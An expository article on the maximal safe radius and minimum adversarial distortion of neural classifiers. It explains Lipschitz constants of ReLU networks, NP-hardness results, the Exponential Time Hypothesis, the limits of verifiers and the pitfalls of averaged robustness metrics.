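# Maximal safe radius, minimum adversarial distortion and the difficulty of computing Lipschitz constants

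## Classifiers, perturbations and computational hardness

In machine learning, a classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. A trained classifier can be right about one input and wrong about another that differs from it by less than a person would notice. The maximal safe radius is how far an input can move in any direction before the classifier's answer changes, and it is a basic measure of how reliable that answer is. Computing it exactly is hard in the formal sense used in complexity theory. Much of the research therefore uses the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the classifier's output can change as its input moves.

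In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues gave the name "adversarial examples" to inputs altered slightly to cause a misclassification. They found one very close to every sample they tried, in every network they studied. One small network classified handwritten digits (images of 28 by 28 pixels, with intensities between 0 and 1). Changes averaging 0.058 per pixel (root mean square) made it misclassify every image in the training set. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on only 5% of the images. The harmful changes lie in directions that random noise almost never takes, which suggests why ordinary testing misses the problem.

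A deliberate search finds harmful changes more reliably than random noise does, but a failed search proves little. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest harmful change with a numerical optimiser, which on a neural network can settle on a solution that is not the best one. If such a search finds nothing, either no harmful change exists or the optimiser missed it. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes a decade in which researchers have repeatedly proposed a defence and shown that it resists the known attacks, and then a stronger or better-tuned attack has weakened it. The claim that no change smaller than ε alters the class covers infinitely many inputs, so a finite number of passed tests cannot establish it, though a single counterexample can refute it. Establishing it requires a proof about the function the classifier computes.

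### Scores, margins and decision boundaries

The input to such a function is a vector $x$ of $d$ real numbers. For an image these are pixel intensities; for text they come from an embedding, a map that turns each word or token into a vector. A score function $F$ converts $x$ into $C$ real numbers, one for each class, and the classifier picks the class with the largest score:

$$f(x) = \arg\max_i F_i(x).$$

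Suppose a classifier gives a film review the scores 2.3 for "positive", 0.8 for "neutral" and −1.1 for "negative". It predicts "positive", and the margin, which is the highest score minus the second highest, is 1.5. The decision boundary consists of the inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score, so the margin is zero.

The scores vary continuously with the input, but the class jumps at the boundary, so the class cannot be Lipschitz unless it is constant. When Brau and colleagues call a classifier Lipschitz, they therefore always mean its score function $F$.

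Multiplying every score by ten makes the margin ten times larger but does not move the decision boundary, so the margin alone does not determine an input's distance from the boundary. Converting a margin into a distance requires knowing how quickly the scores can change as the input changes, and this rate depends on how we measure changes in the input.

### Norms and dual norms

Write $\delta$ for the perturbation, the vector that someone adds to $x$. Three norms are in common use for its size. The 1-norm adds up the absolute values of the coordinates, the 2-norm is ordinary Euclidean length, and the infinity-norm is the largest absolute value of any coordinate. For $\delta = (3, -4, 0)$:

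$$\|\delta\|_1 = 3 + 4 + 0 = 7, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{9 + 16} = 5, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = 4.$$

The choice of norm matters more as the number of coordinates grows. Changing each of the 784 pixels in an image of a digit by 0.01 gives a perturbation of size 0.01 in the infinity-norm, 0.28 in the 2-norm and 7.84 in the 1-norm. Changing a single pixel by 0.28 gives size 0.28 in all three. A perturbation with a small infinity-norm can therefore change every pixel slightly, while a small 1-norm limits the total change across all pixels.

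Each norm has a partner, its dual norm, which answers the following question. A linear function multiplies the coordinates of its input by fixed weights $z$ and adds up the results. How much can its value change if the perturbation has size at most 1? In symbols,

$$\|z\|_* = \sup_{\|\delta\| \le 1} z^\top \delta .$$

For a linear function with weights $z = (3, -4, 0)$ and perturbations of size at most 1, the largest possible change in value depends on the norm that measures the perturbation. Under the infinity-norm, every coordinate can move by 1, so the best perturbation is $(1, -1, 0)$ and the value changes by 7, the 1-norm of $z$. Under the 1-norm, the best perturbation changes only the coordinate with the largest absolute weight, and the value changes by 4, the infinity-norm of $z$. Under the 2-norm, the best perturbation points along $z$ and the value changes by 5, the 2-norm of $z$.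 So the 1-norm and the infinity-norm are dual to each other, and the 2-norm is its own dual. For a classifier, the gradient acts as the weights, so if we measure perturbations in one norm, we measure gradients in its dual.

### ReLU networks and the Lipschitz constant

Most of the hardness results concern networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU computes $\max(0, t)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A hidden layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants, and applies a ReLU to every coordinate of the result. The output layer does the same without the ReLUs.

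For a given input, a unit is on if its value before the ReLU is positive and off otherwise. The activation pattern records which units are on. Among inputs that share a pattern, each ReLU either always passes its value through or always outputs zero, so the network is a single affine function with a constant gradient. A ReLU network is therefore a continuous function made of affine pieces, and the activation pattern determines the gradient of each piece.

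A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to show this:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \max(0,\; 3x_1 + x_2) - \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2).$$

It has four pieces:

| Units on | Formula on the piece | Gradient | 1-norm of gradient | 2-norm | Infinity-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | $2x_1$ | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| only the left one | $3x_1 + x_2$ | (3, 1) | 4 | 3.16 | 3 |
| only the right one | $-x_1 - x_2$ | (−1, −1) | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |
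| neither | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Lipschitz constant of a function with a single real output is the smallest number $L$ for which

$$|f(x) - f(y)| \le L\,\|x - y\| \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } y.$$

A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of output change to input change. The global constant covers all pairs of inputs, while a local constant covers only pairs from a stated region, such as a ball around one input. Dividing a classifier's margin at an input by a suitable constant gives a distance within which the predicted class cannot change.

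For a ReLU network with one output, $L$ equals the largest dual norm of the gradient on any of its linear pieces. The straight line from $x$ to $y$ crosses a number of pieces, and on each the function changes by at most the dual norm of that piece's gradient times the distance covered there. The total change is therefore at most the largest of those norms times $\|x - y\|$. A small step from inside the steepest piece, in the direction that changes the function most, attains this bound. In the example, $L$ is 4 under the infinity-norm on the inputs, about 3.16 under the 2-norm, and 3 under the 1-norm. The steepest piece is one on which a unit is off, because the right-hand unit partly cancels the other when both are on.

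Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, state the formula for the 2-norm, using Rademacher's theorem that a Lipschitz function has a gradient almost everywhere. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, prove it for arbitrary norms and for functions with kinks and several outputs. They also point out that software computes gradients by the chain rule, which can give wrong values at a kink. The function $2x - \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$ equals $x$, so its slope is 1 everywhere, yet PyTorch gives 2 at zero. A search for the steepest gradient among such values would return the wrong constant. Jordan and Dimakis prove that for almost every choice of weights this error does not arise.

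The formula reduces a question about infinitely many pairs of inputs to a search over finitely many pieces, but the number of pieces can be enormous. A single hidden layer of 100 units has at most 5,051 pieces with two inputs, but with 100 inputs or more, all $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) activation patterns can occur. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) states that a network with $d$ inputs and $h$ hidden layers of at most $n$ units each has a number of pieces that grows at most in proportion to $n^{hd}$ for fixed $h$ and $d$.

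However, a large number of candidates does not by itself make a problem hard. A road map also has exponentially many routes between two towns, but a navigation program finds the shortest one quickly because it doesn't have to list them all. Complexity theory addresses whether a similar shortcut exists for computing Lipschitz constants.

### Polynomial time, reductions and NP-hardness

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most some fixed power of the length $n$ of its input, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. At a billion steps per second, an algorithm that takes $n^3$ steps finishes an input of length 100 in a millisecond, while one that takes $2^n$ steps needs about forty trillion years. Complexity theorists use polynomial time as a rough border between feasible and infeasible computation.

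The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. The standard example is 3-SAT. An instance is a formula such as

(*a* or *b* or not *c*) and (not *a* or *c* or *d*),

with at most three variables in each bracket, and the question is whether some choice of true and false makes the whole formula true. Here setting *a* and *c* to true works, and checking that takes a moment. Finding such a choice among $2^n$ possibilities is another matter when there are hundreds of variables and thousands of brackets.

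A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time procedure that translates every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. A fast algorithm for B therefore gives a fast algorithm for A, since one can translate an instance of A and solve the result. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. If P ≠ NP, which most researchers believe but nobody has proved, no polynomial-time algorithm solves an NP-hard problem. To prove that B is NP-hard, one reduces a known NP-hard problem to B; reducing B to the known problem would not show that B is hard. For Lipschitz constants, the proof encodes an instance of a known hard problem in the weights of a network, so that computing the network's Lipschitz constant would give the answer to that instance.

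This worst-case result rules out an algorithm that is both fast and correct on every instance, but it does not show how hard any particular network is. The networks in a hardness proof have weights chosen to encode a puzzle, and training may never produce anything like them. A network with one input and one hidden layer is easy, because its pieces are intervals on a line and a computer can check them all. The exact algorithm of Jordan and Dimakis needs exponential time in the worst case, but the solvers it relies on usually finish much sooner. Jordan and Dimakis do not expect the algorithm to scale to the largest image classifiers. Someone with a specific trained network can reasonably try an exact method, but it is not guaranteed to finish.

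Another way around NP-hardness is to accept an approximate answer. An algorithm's approximation ratio is the largest factor by which its answer can differ from the true value. If a network's Lipschitz constant is 10, an algorithm that gives upper bounds with ratio 2 may return anything from 10 to 20. Some NP-hard problems allow good ratios. Satisfying as many clauses of a 3-SAT formula as possible is NP-hard, but an algorithm can achieve a ratio of 2 with very little computation by setting all variables to true, then all to false, and keeping the assignment that satisfies more clauses. Every clause is satisfied by at least one of these assignments, so one of them satisfies at least half the clauses. For other problems, even a large ratio is NP-hard to achieve. Knowing that a problem is NP-hard to solve exactly is not enough to determine which kind it is.

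### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-hardness also leaves open how slow the best algorithm has to be. Trying every assignment solves 3-SAT in about $2^n$ steps for $n$ variables. An algorithm that Monien and Speckenmeyer published in 1985 needs about $1.618^n$, as Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that for some constant $\varepsilon > 0$ no algorithm solves 3-SAT in $O(2^{\varepsilon n})$ time. If ETH holds, the base of the exponential cannot come arbitrarily close to 1. ETH is stronger than P ≠ NP, and for a quarter of a century researchers used it to derive precise lower bounds on running times, including some for neural networks.

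The hypothesis is false. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a 3-SAT algorithm, found by an AI model, that beats $2^{\varepsilon n}$ for every $\varepsilon$. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) has a formal version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. A month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass gave an elementary refutation in 18 pages, which Cook (2026) describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of the two October algorithms as

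$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}.$$

The exponent grows only slightly more slowly than $n$. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses (the bracketed parts of the formula), far more than any computer could store. The algorithm therefore won't solve any practical problem faster, and P versus NP remains open.

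The premise available to theorists has changed. Brunner and colleagues propose returning to an older and weaker one, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in $O(2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}})$ time for any constant $\varepsilon > 0$. It rules out an exponent such as $s^{0.99}$, where $s$ counts variables and clauses together, but allows $s/\log s$, as Molter (2026) notes in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*. The new algorithms do not contradict it, and many of the old lower bounds follow from it with a slightly smaller exponent.

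Theorems that a neural network problem is NP-hard don't depend on ETH, so they still hold. Two other results did assume ETH and now need a different premise. Jordan and Dimakis used it to prove that no fast algorithm can even approximate certain Lipschitz constants well, and Froese and colleagues used it to conclude that checking every piece of a network is essentially the best possible method.

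## The two measures and how they are related

Any claim about how hard the maximal safe radius is to compute depends on an exact definition. Fix a classifier $f$, an input $x$, a norm, and a domain $D$ of inputs that count as possible. Call a radius $r$ safe if every input in $D$ at distance $r$ or less from $x$ has the same class as $x$. The maximal safe radius is

$$\rho(x) = \sup\{\, r \ge 0 : r \text{ is safe} \,\}.$$

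The minimum adversarial distortion starts from the inputs that do change the class:

$$\Delta(x) = \inf\{\, \|x' - x\| : x' \in D,\; f(x') \ne f(x) \,\}.$$

The supremum of a set is the smallest number that no member exceeds, and the infimum is the largest number that no member falls below. A set such as "all numbers less than 1" has no maximum, but its supremum is 1. If no input in $D$ has a different class, the infimum is infinite by convention.

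The two numbers are always equal, and the proof has two halves:

1. Suppose $r$ is safe. Then every class-changing input lies farther away than $r$, so $\Delta(x) \ge r$. This holds for every safe $r$, so $\Delta(x) \ge \rho(x)$.
2. Suppose $r < \Delta(x)$. Then no class-changing input lies within distance $r$, because its distance would be below the infimum. So $r$ is safe and $\rho(x) \ge r$. This holds for every $r$ below $\Delta(x)$, so $\rho(x) \ge \Delta(x)$.

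The proof does not use continuity or anything specific to neural networks. It works for any classifier and any measure of distance.

### Where the two names come from

"Maximal safe radius" and "minimum adversarial distortion" are names for nearly the same formula. The first comes from *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018), which uses the wording "maximum safe radius" but formally defines it as a minimum, the distance from the input to the nearest adversarial example. The second comes from *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), which defines it as the smallest distortion over all adversarial examples of an input.

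La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, link the terms "maximal safe radius" and "minimum adversarial distortion" with the words "or, dually". They define the maximal safe radius as the largest $\varepsilon$ for which every input in the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around the original input has the same class as the original. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, had already used both descriptions for the same number. They introduce $r_0$ as the radius of the largest ball without a class change, and a page later call it the minimum adversarial distortion.

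*Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) had earlier defined the same quantity under a third name, "pointwise robustness", as the infimum of the radii that are not safe. The values are equal because every radius smaller than a safe one is also safe, so the safe radii form an interval starting at zero and the unsafe radii begin where it ends.

### A linear classifier and a small network

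For a linear classifier the radius has a closed form. Take two classes and let $g(x) = w^\top x + b$ be the score of the predicted class minus the score of the other, so that $g(x)$ is the margin. A perturbation $\delta$ changes $g$ by $w^\top \delta$. By the definition of the dual norm, a perturbation of size $r$ can lower $g$ by at most $r\|w\|_*$, and some perturbation of that size does lower it by exactly this much. The margin therefore reaches zero at distance

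$$\rho(x) = \frac{g(x)}{\|w\|_*}.$$

With the weights $(3, -4, 0)$ and a margin of 10, the radius is $10/7 \approx 1.43$ in the infinity-norm, $10/5 = 2$ in the 2-norm and $10/4 = 2.5$ in the 1-norm.

With more than two classes, each rival $j$ has its own gap $F_y(x) - F_j(x)$ to the predicted class $y$ and its own weight difference $w_y - w_j$. The radius is the smallest of the resulting quotients:

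$$\rho(x) = \min_{j \ne y} \frac{F_y(x) - F_j(x)}{\|w_y - w_j\|_*}.$$

The nearest competing class need not be the one with the second-highest score. In the earlier film review example, the scores were 2.3 for "positive", 0.8 for "neutral" and −1.1 for "negative". Suppose they come from a linear classifier, and the difference between the weight vectors has dual norm 1 for "positive" and "neutral" but 4 for "positive" and "negative". Then "neutral" ties with "positive" at distance 1.5, while "negative" ties with it at $3.4/4 = 0.85$, despite having the lowest score. To save time, Bastani and colleagues search only for a change to the second-highest class, which in this example would overestimate the radius by at least three quarters.

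A network with ReLUs has no such formula, but a small one can be worked out by hand. Let

$$g(x_1, x_2) = 1 - \max(0, x_1) - \max(0, x_2),$$

and let the classifier keep its class as long as $g$ is positive. At the origin $g = 1$. Since $\max(0, t) \le |t|$, the two ReLUs together subtract at most $|x_1| + |x_2|$, which is the 1-norm of the perturbation. That sum is at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the 2-norm and at most twice the infinity-norm. So $g$ stays positive as long as the perturbation is smaller than 1, $1/\sqrt{2}$ or $1/2$ in the respective norm. In each case there is an input at exactly that distance where $g = 0$:

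| Norm | Radius at the origin | A nearest input with $g = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1-norm | 1 | (1, 0) |
| 2-norm | 0.707 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| infinity-norm | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) |

A perturbation's infinity-norm is at most its 2-norm, which is at most its 1-norm, so a classifier's radii at a given input follow the same order. The same classifier can have a radius of 0.5 in one norm and 1 in another at the same input, so comparing radii measured in different norms does not reliably show which of two networks is more robust.

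The same network shows that the linear formula does not carry over, because the margin and the gradient at an input do not together determine its radius. At $(-1, -1)$ both ReLUs are off, so $g$ is again 1 but its gradient is zero. Dividing the margin by the norm of that gradient would give an infinite radius. The true radius is finite because the ReLUs switch on once the coordinates become positive. It is 1.5 in the infinity-norm and 2 in the other two norms.

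### Ties at the boundary

The two classes tie at the nearest input with $g = 0$, so the classifier needs a rule for breaking ties. For example, a classifier with one input $x$ and margin $1 - x$ has a tie at $x = 1$. Suppose the starting point is $x = 0$. If the tie goes to the original class, the largest safe radius is 1, but there is no smallest class-changing input, because the class changes only above 1. If the tie goes to the other class, the smallest class-changing perturbation has size 1, but there is no largest safe radius, because every radius below 1 is safe and 1 is not.

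More generally, whenever the radius is finite, either a largest safe radius or a smallest class-changing perturbation exists, but not both. The ball of radius $\rho(x)$ is safe unless some class-changing input lies at distance exactly $\rho(x)$. The "largest" radius of La Malfa and colleagues and the "smallest" distortion of Weng and colleagues, taken literally, therefore cannot both exist at the same input. Defining the radius as a supremum and the distortion as an infimum avoids this problem.

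Work on verification usually counts a tie as unsafe. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) calls a network robust at an input if and only if the smallest margin over the closed ball is positive, and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) requires every other score to be strictly lower. Under this convention, with continuous scores, the ball of radius exactly $\rho(x)$ is never safe. The alternative is to follow the software's tie-breaking rule. Software often returns the first of the tied classes, in which case the safety of that ball depends on the order of the classes.

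The choice usually affects only this single ball and does not change $\rho(x)$. The exception is when the margin falls to zero but never goes below it. For example, the margin $\max(0, 1 - x)$, which a ReLU network can easily produce, is zero for every $x \ge 1$, so the radius at $x = 0$ is 1 if ties count as unsafe and infinite if they go to the original class. For the same reason, "distance to the decision boundary" can safely be used to mean the radius only when ties count as class changes.

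### Inputs that are already misclassified

Both definitions compare $f(x')$ with $f(x)$, and neither mentions the true class. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) separates this choice from two others in the literature. Write $c(x)$ for the true class of $x$. An altered input $x'$ counts as adversarial

- under "prediction change", if $f(x') \ne f(x)$;
- under "corrupted instance", if $f(x') \ne c(x)$;
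- under "error region", if $f(x') \ne c(x')$.

If the classifier is right about $x$ and the true class does not change nearby, the three agree. If it is wrong about $x$, the last two give a distance of zero, since $x$ itself counts as adversarial. Prediction change still gives the distance the input must move before the classifier's prediction changes. A large radius at such an input is not reassuring because, as Brau and colleagues put it, a certificate there guarantees only that the model stays confidently wrong throughout a neighbourhood.

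Weng and colleagues leave misclassified images out of their experiments on adversarial distortion. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) adopts the corrupted-instance definition because it studies the risk of error. It notes that the error-region version is usually impossible to measure because the perturbed inputs have no labels.

The error-region definition does capture something that the other two miss. A large enough change to a photograph of a 3 turns it into a photograph of an 8, and the classifier ought to change its answer. Correct classification therefore puts a ceiling on the radii. If $x$ and $z$ belong to different classes and the classifier is right about both, then

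$$\rho(x) + \rho(z) \le \|x - z\|,$$

provided that the straight line between them lies in the domain. Otherwise two safe balls would share an input, which would need to have both classes at once.

### Bounded domains and target classes

Pixel intensities lie between 0 and 1, so the domain for images is a box. Shrinking the domain can only remove possible class changes, so it never lowers the radius. In the example network, if only $x_1$ may change, the radius at the origin is 1 in all three norms. If both coordinates may change but must stay between 0 and 0.4, $g$ never falls below 0.2, so the radius is infinite.

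If a classifier assigns at least two classes on its domain and any change within the domain is permitted, every input can be changed into one with a different class, so its radius is at most the diameter of the domain. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) accordingly defines prediction-change robustness only for classifiers that are not constant. The radius can be infinite when the permitted changes depend on the input, as when La Malfa and colleagues let only chosen words of a text vary. They divide the radius by the diameter of the permitted region, so a value above 1 means that no permitted change alters the class. Wu and colleagues search only up to a chosen distance $d$ and, if they find that no adversarial example exists there, set the radius to a number slightly above $d$. That number means only that the radius exceeds $d$, so it should not be averaged with measured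 radii.

Wu and colleagues' definition is also targeted, meaning that it measures the distance to the nearest input that the network assigns to a specified class $t$. The untargeted distortion, $\Delta(x)$ above, is the minimum of the targeted distortions over all $t \ne f(x)$. A targeted radius rules out only misclassification as $t$. For example, within the targeted radius for "negative", a positive review can still be classified as "neutral".

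The distortion needed to cause an error can vary widely with the target class. For a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Weng and colleagues measured how far a strong attack had to move an image in the 2-norm. The average was 0.188 when the target was the highest-scoring class other than the true one, 0.372 for a random target, and 0.836 for the class the network scored as least likely. The true minimum distortions may be smaller, because these are the distances the attack achieved. Even so, a paper that reports only distortions for random or least-likely targets overstates its network's robustness to an attacker who will accept any error.

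### From one input to a test set

The maximal safe radius is defined for a single input. To describe a whole classifier, most papers instead fix a radius $\varepsilon$ and report robust accuracy, which Brau and colleagues define as the probability that an input is both correctly classified and safe at radius $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0$ this is ordinary accuracy, and it never rises as $\varepsilon$ grows. Robust accuracy requires only a yes-or-no answer for each input, which is less information than the radius. An input that fails just below $\varepsilon$ counts the same as one that fails at $\varepsilon/100$, and a correctly classified input that is safe at $\varepsilon$ counts the same however far its safe radius extends beyond $\varepsilon$.

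The obvious alternative is to average the radii, as both Wu and colleagues and La Malfa and colleagues suggest. If misclassified inputs count as zero, the average is exactly the area under the curve of robust accuracy plotted against $\varepsilon$. Curves with very different shapes can have similar areas. Consider two classifiers that are right about all ten inputs of a small test set:

| | Radii | Average | Robust accuracy at 0.25 | Robust accuracy at 0.5 |
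|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | ten inputs at 0.3 | 0.30 | 100% | 0% |
| Classifier B | six at 0.05, four at 1.0 | 0.43 | 40% | 40% |

B has the better average, but a tiny perturbation is enough to change its classification of most inputs. Robust accuracy at a single radius is also unreliable for comparison, because the ranking reverses between radii of 0.25 and 0.5.

Bastani and colleagues proposed two numbers in place of one. Adversarial frequency is the share of inputs whose radius is at most $\varepsilon$, and adversarial severity is the average radius of those inputs. A smaller average means worse failures. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, A has a frequency of 100% and an average of 0.3, while B has a frequency of 60% and an average of 0.05. B fails less often, but much smaller perturbations cause its failures. They consider frequency more important in most cases and use severity to separate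 networks with similar frequencies.

Averages have misled researchers in practice. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) studied a method that classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. The share of copies that receive this answer is used to calculate a certified radius, which is a lower bound on the maximal safe radius of the resulting classifier, proved to hold with a stated confidence. Sun and colleagues proved that a classifier that always gives the same answer can reach an arbitrarily high average certified radius, given enough noisy copies. The exact radius of such a classifier is infinite at every input, so its average is infinite if it is right about even one input.

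Their numerical example uses a test set split evenly between two classes. It compares such a constant classifier with one that gives the correct class 90% of the votes on every input. With 50 noisy copies per input, the constant classifier has the higher average, 0.565 against 0.544. With 100 copies it falls behind, 0.750 against 0.756, and with 200 it leads again, 0.913 against 0.909. Beyond 200 it always leads, although it misclassifies half the inputs and the other classifier misclassifies none.

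The certified radius grows very steeply as the vote approaches unanimity. Raising the winning share from 99% to 99.9% adds as much radius as raising the correct class's share from 0% to 76%. A training method can therefore raise its average radius by working on inputs that are already easy. Sun and colleagues found that the leading methods do this, and that they lower the correct share of votes on hard inputs compared with plain training on noisy images. They reached the best average certified radius then reported on CIFAR-10 by discarding hard inputs during training, giving more weight to easy ones, and searching for difficult noise.

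They recommend reporting the whole distribution of vote shares. For networks without voting, the counterpart is the distribution of the radii, which Bosman, Hoos and van Rijn compute with a verifier, one input at a time, in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*. For most networks trained on adversarial examples, Bosman and colleagues found that the radii do not follow a log-normal distribution, so the two parameters of a log-normal cannot adequately describe the full set of values. On some networks for CIFAR-10 and for traffic signs, the amount of computation needed for complete verification limited how precisely they could determine the radii.

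## What bounds on the radius guarantee, and why the exact radius is hard to compute

Researchers usually know only a lower and an upper bound on an input's maximal safe radius. The lower bound is a certified radius, and the upper bound is the size of the smallest class-changing perturbation found so far. A certified radius of 0.03 requires a proof that no perturbation within that radius changes the class. An adversarial example at distance 0.08 proves that the maximal safe radius is at most 0.08, but a smaller perturbation may also change the class.

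A loose lower bound underestimates a classifier's robustness, which is wasteful but safe, while a loose upper bound overestimates it.

Weng and colleagues compared their lower bounds and an attack's distortion with the exact minimum distortion on networks small enough to compute it. They averaged the results over 100 images of handwritten digits with random target classes, using the infinity-norm. For a network with one hidden layer of 20 units, the best lower bound was 0.031, the exact distortion 0.078 and the attack's distortion 0.081. With a second hidden layer of 20 units, the three values were 0.023, 0.068 and 0.081. The attack's distortion was closer to the exact value than the lower bound was in both networks, which they could determine only by computing the exact value.

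### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is a program that takes a classifier, an input and a radius, and tries to prove that the radius is safe. It is sound if every radius it declares safe is safe, and complete if it always returns a proof or a counterexample. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound but useless. A program that declares a radius safe whenever an attack fails is unsound, even though it always gives an answer.

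A complete verifier determines only whether a given radius is safe, but bisection can use it to approximate the maximal safe radius. Bisection starts with an interval whose lower end is safe (zero will do) and whose upper end is unsafe. It tests the midpoint, which becomes the new lower end if it is safe and the new upper end otherwise. Each test halves the interval, so ten tests narrow an interval of length 0.1 to less than 0.0001. This works because every radius below a safe one is also safe. With an incomplete verifier, "unknown" has to count as a failure, so the lower end is still a proved bound, but the upper end is no longer guaranteed to be unsafe.

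In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested five inputs at five radii each on a network from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The network has 5 inputs and 300 ReLUs. For one input, their verifier proved that 0.025 is safe and found a counterexample at 0.05, so the maximal safe radius lies between the two. The proof took 609 seconds, and finding the counterexample took 24 seconds. For another input, every radius tested was safe, but the proof took 6 seconds at 0.01 and four hours at 0.1. More ReLUs can switch on or off in a larger ball, so the verifier has more cases to rule out.

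### What a certificate leaves open

A sound certificate shows that a prediction is stable but gives no evidence that it is correct. The certificate also covers only one input, and another input just outside the ball may have a tiny radius. Katz and colleagues describe a check for all inputs, which places two copies of the network side by side and tests whether inputs within a distance δ of each other always give similar outputs. This check is harder because it doubles the number of ReLUs and is not restricted to a small region, and they managed it only for small networks.

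The guarantee is also limited to the chosen norm. Turning a camera slightly can change some pixels by a large amount, so a small ball in the infinity-norm need not contain the new image. Verifiers can handle such changes if someone describes them mathematically, but so far only over narrow ranges. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a set of problems about camera movement in which typical shifts are a hundredth of a millimetre.

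Rounding is a subtler problem. The proofs are about networks that compute with real numbers, but the deployed network and most verifiers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after every operation. The verifier of Katz and colleagues checks its accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recomputes its equations if the error exceeds $10^{-6}$. They say this raises confidence in the results but does not guarantee soundness.

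Rounding affects counterexamples too. Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by no more than a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample for the same question could both count as correct. Since 2026, the input must satisfy its constraints exactly. If the output meets its constraints only to within $10^{-4}$, the tool still earns its points, but the organisers do not use the result as evidence against another tool's proof.

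Verifiers also have ordinary bugs. The competition deducts 150 points for an incorrect result and awards 10 for a correct one. In 2026 the organisers counted 94 results from NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, and one from the winner as incorrect or lacking a counterexample. Disagreements between tools expose some errors, but a false proof can go unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues propose, as a long-term goal, that every verifier output a proof that a separate program can check.

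### Encoding logic in a ReLU network

Katz and colleagues also proved that the exact question is NP-complete, meaning that it is both NP-hard and in NP. They asked whether any input to a ReLU network satisfies a given set of linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs, which is slightly more general than asking about robustness. For robustness in the infinity-norm, the input constraints describe the ball, and the output constraint is that another class scores at least as high as the original class.

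The proof translates a 3-SAT formula into a network. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Three kinds of gadget do the logic:

- "Not $x$" becomes $1 - x$.
- A clause with literals $q_1, q_2, q_3$ (variables or their negations) becomes $y = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$. This is 1 if at least one literal is true and 0 if none is. The ReLU prevents a clause with two or three true literals from counting more than once.
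- The whole formula becomes the sum of the clause values, and the output constraint requires this sum to equal the number of clauses.

Take the formula (*a* or *b* or not *c*) and (not *a* or *c* or *d*). The clause values simplify to

$$y_1 = 1 - \max(0,\; c - a - b), \qquad y_2 = 1 - \max(0,\; a - c - d).$$

Setting *a* and *c* to 1 and the others to 0 gives $y_1 + y_2 = 2$, so the formula is true. Setting only *a* to 1 gives $y_2 = 0$ and a sum of 1.

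However, network inputs are real numbers. If every input is ½, the three literals of every clause add up to 1.5, every clause value is 1, and the network accepts any formula at all, including unsatisfiable ones. The proof therefore needs a gadget that forces each input close to 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues use

$$\max(0,\; \varepsilon - x) + \max(0,\; x - 1 + \varepsilon)$$

and require the result to lie between 0 and ε. As printed, this does not work, because the expression stays in that range for every $x$ from 0 to 1. At $x = ½$ it is zero. An expression that does work is $x - \max(0,\, 2x - 1)$, which for $x$ between 0 and 1 is the distance from $x$ to the nearer of 0 and 1. Requiring it to be zero leaves only those two values.

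Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, repaired this step and also found a flaw in the argument that the problem belongs to NP. In that argument, the short proof of a "yes" is the satisfying input itself, which might need too many digits to be short. An activation pattern avoids this difficulty because it takes only one bit per unit. Once the pattern fixes the state of every ReLU, the remaining problem is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. Sälzer and Lange also proved that the original problem is already NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer.

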